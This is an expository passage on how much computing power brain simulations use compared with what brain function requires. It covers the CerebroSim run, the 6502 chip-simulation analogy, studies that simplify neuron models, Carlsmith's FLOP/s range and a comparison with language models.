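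The largest of the brain-based runs is CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues presented in September 2026. It has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. Its sustained speed was 24.44 petaflops, or 1.1 percent of the nodes' combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops. Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery as primarily memory-bound. Communication was also inefficient, because the average message between processors was 357 bytes and the network approaches its full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. The team bundled messages and sent them early, which made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard methods.

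The strengths of CerebroSim's synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues thought there was too little biological evidence to set learning rules for a whole brain. Leaving out learning also saves memory, because the program, like Izhikevich's, can regenerate synapses from the same random seed each time a spike arrives instead of storing them. In a test on a small part of the model, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index reduced memory use to 22 percent of its previous level. The whole-brain model still needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory.

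The figure of 24.44 petaflops is the speed at which the program did arithmetic, not the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, in which the machine performed 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Feng and colleagues do not state how much biological time this covered, so the speed needed to run the model in real time cannot be calculated. It would be 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s if the run covered one second of biological time, and 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s if it covered 100 seconds.

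| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Machine memory per synapse | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 260 | 11 bytes | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | 96 bytes | 2,400 |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 5 bytes | 65 to 119 |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,200 | 27 bytes (on 4,608 nodes) | not stated |

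All three runs with at least as many neurons as a human brain gave each neuron far fewer synapses than the K computer did. In 2013, Diesmann said that exascale machines, which he hoped to see within a decade, would be able to simulate the whole brain down to individual neurons and synapses. CerebroSim simulated as many neurons as a human brain has on such a machine 13 years later. Whether it also had enough synapses depends on which estimate of the brain's total is used. It matched the lower estimate but had only a tenth of the 10^15 behind RIKEN's "1 percent" figure. Storing 10^15 learning synapses at 24 bytes each would take 24 petabytes, not counting bookkeeping data, and LineShine's 22,680 nodes have 13 petabytes of memory in total.

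## Whether the cost of detailed simulation says what brain function costs

People usually cite the computing power a brain simulation uses to support one of two claims. One is that a computer that powerful would be enough to do what a brain does, which fails if the simulation leaves out something the brain relies on. The other is that a less powerful computer would not be enough, which fails if the simulation includes work that the brain's abilities don't depend on.

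### Whether it is enough

None of the human-scale runs described so far did what a brain does. IBM's network followed a chip design, and CerebroSim's synapses can't learn. The Fudan group came closest, by tuning its model until the simulated activity resembled a person's brain scans at rest and during a visual task. But a network's activity could resemble those scans even if the network couldn't do the task.

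Smaller networks of point neurons do perform tasks. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith's simulations, which use integrate-and-fire neurons to recognise numbers and predict number sequences. The best known has about 2.5 million neurons. Eliasmith's group chose the connections to make the network perform those tasks. Its success shows that simple neurons can do useful work, but it doesn't show whether a brain-sized network with estimated wiring would.

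Modellers mainly lack data. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no method has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Wiring maps usually lack the molecular information that would show how strong each connection is. Recordings and wiring maps from the same animal are extremely rare, and even good recordings often fit many different model settings. Modellers working at human scale therefore have to set most of the connections and their strengths using averages and random draws.

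The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that computing power helps little without this data. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. With the same computing power per neuron as the detailed mouse cortex run, simulating all of them in real time would take about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what a single graphics processor could do in 2020. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. By 2025, models could reproduce specific behaviours.

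Some neuroscientists still think a detailed simulation would be enough in principle to match the brain. In a lecture Carlsmith quotes, Jonathan Pillow said that a whole-brain model that included the opening and closing of every ion channel could clearly do anything the brain can. He may well be right, but this assumes the model has the correct wiring and settings. The runs so far show only that a machine can carry out that amount of calculation.

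### Whether it is needed

Even a simulation that did everything a brain does would not show the minimum computing power those abilities require. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge across a river when the only existing one contains 100,000 bricks. You can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

A computer chip is a useful example because people know both what it does and how much computing power it takes to simulate. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. Engineers had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors and written a program that simulates each one. The simulated chip can run Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, so in this case simulating the transistors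 is enough to reproduce what the chip does.

It is also very slow. Jonas and Kording simulated 1,000 clock cycles per second, whereas the real chip runs at about a million. Ten seconds of a game would therefore take nearly three hours. NESdev Wiki's *6502*, a history of these simulators, describes another version that was also a thousand times slower than the chip, on a computer "perhaps two million times faster" than it. Applying the conversion rule used for brains gives

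2 million × 1,000 = 2 billion

so playing Space Invaders in real time would seem to take a computer two billion times as powerful as a 6502. In fact it takes one 6502, which executes a few hundred thousand simple instructions per second and has no floating-point hardware at all.

Some of the two billion is probably idle capacity, as in the estimates from supercomputers' peak speeds. The figure also depends on how efficiently the simulation is programmed. Steil's *perfect6502* describes an optimised version that runs at one thirtieth of the chip's speed on a high-end processor from 2020. If that processor was no faster than the earlier computer, the ratio falls to 60 million for the same chip and games.

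The ratio also depends on the level of detail. These simulators treat each transistor as a switch and each wire as high, low or floating. Modelling the currents inside the transistors would take much more computation and would not improve the game. NESdev Wiki describes a less detailed version that replaced most of the transistors with logic gates on a reprogrammable chip. With a clock only about 50 times faster than the original's, it ran at full speed and played Space Invaders in a real Atari console.

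Finding such a shortcut requires knowing how the system works. Jonas and Kording tested whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how the 6502 works. They disabled transistors one at a time, compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen, and looked for patterns across all the transistors. They knew the complete wiring and had perfect recordings, but the methods did not reveal the chip's organisation into registers, adders and instruction decoders. Similarly, an equivalent of the brain that needs much less computing power could be possible long before anyone works out how to build it.

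### Brains and chips

The chip is an imperfect guide to the brain because engineers designed the 6502 so that its transistors would behave as switches and programmers could ignore the physics. Brains evolved under no such requirement, so any chemical process in a neuron might affect what an animal does. Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising from processors to brains, noting that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and that the brain has hundreds of types of neuron while the chip has one type of transistor.

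Even the 6502 behaves partly like this. According to NESdev Wiki, the version built from logic gates passed a test of every official instruction but failed on 16 unsupported ones. The designers never planned what those instructions would do, and the results depend on analogue details of the circuit. A brain has no manual that separates official behaviour from accidents, so modellers can't tell in advance which details they can leave out. The example shows that simulating a system can take millions or billions of times more computing power than doing the system's job, but not how large the ratio is for a brain.

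Experts disagree about whether evolution tends to make neurons more complex. Two who spoke to Carlsmith thought that early neurons did something simple, and that evolution was more likely to recombine these simple neurons than to add elaborate computation inside them. De Schutter thought that evolution works by adding complexity, and that there are good reasons for the complexity we find.

Brain modellers have also disagreed about how much detail their simulations need. Markram argued that once modellers start to abstract, they cannot know whether the model still reflects the brain. When IBM announced its cat-scale simulation in November 2009, he called the claim a scam in an open letter to the company's chief technology officer because the simulation used point neurons. Critics of his Blue Brain project complained that it had accumulated a great deal of detail without producing interesting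 behaviour.

Both criticisms are fair. IBM had matched a cat's cortex in the number of cells and synapses, but that is little evidence that its network worked like one. Markram had not shown that the extra biology in his detailed columns did anything useful. Carlsmith noticed that experts often differ on whether to accept a simple model until someone shows that it fails, or to assume that all the biology matters until someone shows that it doesn't. The evidence is too weak to settle the question, so their estimates depend largely on which assumption they start from.

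### How much detail modellers can remove

A more direct approach is to simplify a detailed model and see what changes. Blue Brain did this with its own cortical circuit in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues, 2016), which Markram co-wrote. The team replaced all 31,346 detailed neurons with point neurons. They first moved every synapse from the branches to the cell body and added a filter to imitate how the branches weaken and delay its signal. They then fitted a point neuron to each cell, using 180 seconds of simulated activity for the fit and another 60 to test it. About 20 percent of the fits failed, and the team replaced each with a successful one from another cell of the same type.

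The simplified circuit behaved much like the original. It moved from irregular to synchronised activity at almost the same calcium level, and most cells responded to a simulated whisker touch much as they had in the original. But its peak response to stimulation was about 25 percent weaker, and the response spread less well to the edges. Correlations between groups of neurons also faded over a shorter distance, 176 micrometres instead of 284. When the team reduced the background current that kept the cells near their firing threshold, the simplified circuit stayed more active than the original.

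Rössert and colleagues could not tell whether these differences came from point neurons in general or from their particular method, which can't reproduce nonlinear computation within individual branches. It is also unclear whether a 25 percent weaker response matters, because the circuit performs no task. Rössert and colleagues did not measure how much computer time their method saved. By Cremonesi and Schürmann's count, simulating a point neuron takes about 37,000 times less arithmetic than simulating a detailed one, but the filters on thousands of separate synapses would offset part of that saving.

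The best-known evidence that neurons are hard to simplify comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who released their work in 2019 and published it in 2021. They trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single large cortical neuron. A seven-layer network predicted the model neuron's spikes to the millisecond and explained 94.6 percent of the variation in its voltage. Carlsmith calculates that running this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Much of the difficulty came from one type of synaptic receptor, NMDA. When the team removed its effects from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

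Scaled up to a whole brain, the seven-layer network would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Per neuron, this is more than twice the arithmetic that Cremonesi and Schürmann counted for Blue Brain's detailed cortex model, although the comparison is rough because the cells differ. Beniaguev's team found that the network still ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed cell model, presumably because deep networks use modern hardware much more efficiently.

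The team recognised that the network's size is also an upper limit on the size needed to imitate the cell. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same detailed cell with the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, a model with only about 8,000 trainable parameters. At two operations per parameter per millisecond, it would need roughly 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, about a thousand times less than the seven-layer network.

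| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron in real time | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire (Cremonesi and Schürmann) | 2.3 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^18 |
| Blue Brain detailed (Cremonesi and Schürmann) | 8.5 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^20 |
| Seven-layer network (Beniaguev) | 2 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^21 |

The whole-brain figures based on Beniaguev's cell are probably too high even for this level of accuracy, because they count every neuron as a large cortical one, and most of the brain's neurons are much smaller cells in the cerebellum. Predicting a cell's output may also take far more computation than the cell contributes to any task. Carlsmith notes that needing a supercomputer to forecast a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

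Evidence from an insect's whole brain favours simple neuron models and shows that accurate wiring can matter more than detailed cells. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, connected according to a real wiring diagram. When they activated its taste neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and water and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. If each neuron update took as much computation as in the K computer's model, the whole fly brain would take about 10^10 FLOP/s, less than the mouse cortex simulation used for a single cell. However, the predictions concern feeding and grooming circuits, and a mammal's cortex may depend more on what happens inside its dendrites.

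### Estimates of the cost of function

Carlsmith tried to estimate the cost of the brain's abilities directly. He reasoned that a process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out the rest. His range comes from three inputs:

- Synapses in the brain: 10^14 to 10^15
- Spikes arriving at each synapse: 0.1 to 1 per second
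- Arithmetic per arriving spike: 1 to 100 FLOP

Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, and 100 leaves room for effects such as changes in the signal's strength over time. The firing rates are lower than in most simulations, mainly because spikes use so much energy. By one estimate Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each cortical neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He thought the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s could also cover learning and the calculation of when each neuron fires.

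Dendrites are the main reason the range might be too low. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s by including the computations that dendrites and other parts of the cell might perform. Carlsmith gives an argument against such high figures that came from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. If a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, raises the total only to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more of these steps than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

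However, this assumes that the program processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimate counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the program had to recalculate 100 or 1,000 dendritic branches every millisecond, even when no spikes arrived, the computation required could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Carlsmith thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires, although several experts told him that a few extra units per neuron would suffice.

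Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. He saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. An energy argument supports the upper figure. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain, which runs on 20 watts, can perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, and he stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of these numbers.

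His 10^15 is about two million times lower than the 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s estimated from the detailed mouse cortex run. Scaled to a whole brain, the arithmetic in the K computer's point-neuron simulation comes to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within his range. This agreement is only weak support for his estimate, because both calculations use the same simple model of a synapse. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats the necessary level of detail as an open empirical question. It proposes collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then testing which details a faithful model needs.

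### A comparison with language models

AI systems provide evidence about function without any model of a neuron. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter it uses. Many large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use only some of their parameters for each token. For a model that uses 50 billion and writes 100 tokens per second, the cost is

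2 × 50 billion × 100 = 10^13 FLOP/s

which is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about 200 million times below the estimate from the mouse cortex run. Language models can now solve complex software problems and university competition mathematics, two of his examples of what a brain can do. Even if a hard problem took 100 copies working in parallel, the total would be 10^15 FLOP/s. For these tasks at least, the computing power of a detailed brain simulation is clearly not necessary.

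The brain also controls a body, interprets what the eyes see and keeps learning from experience, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Training is a separate process that takes much more computation than running the model. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used a billion times more computation in training than it needs to classify one image. The brain may also be much more efficient at some tasks than at writing code. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, those tasks determine the figure for the whole brain, even if a language model needs little computation to write software.
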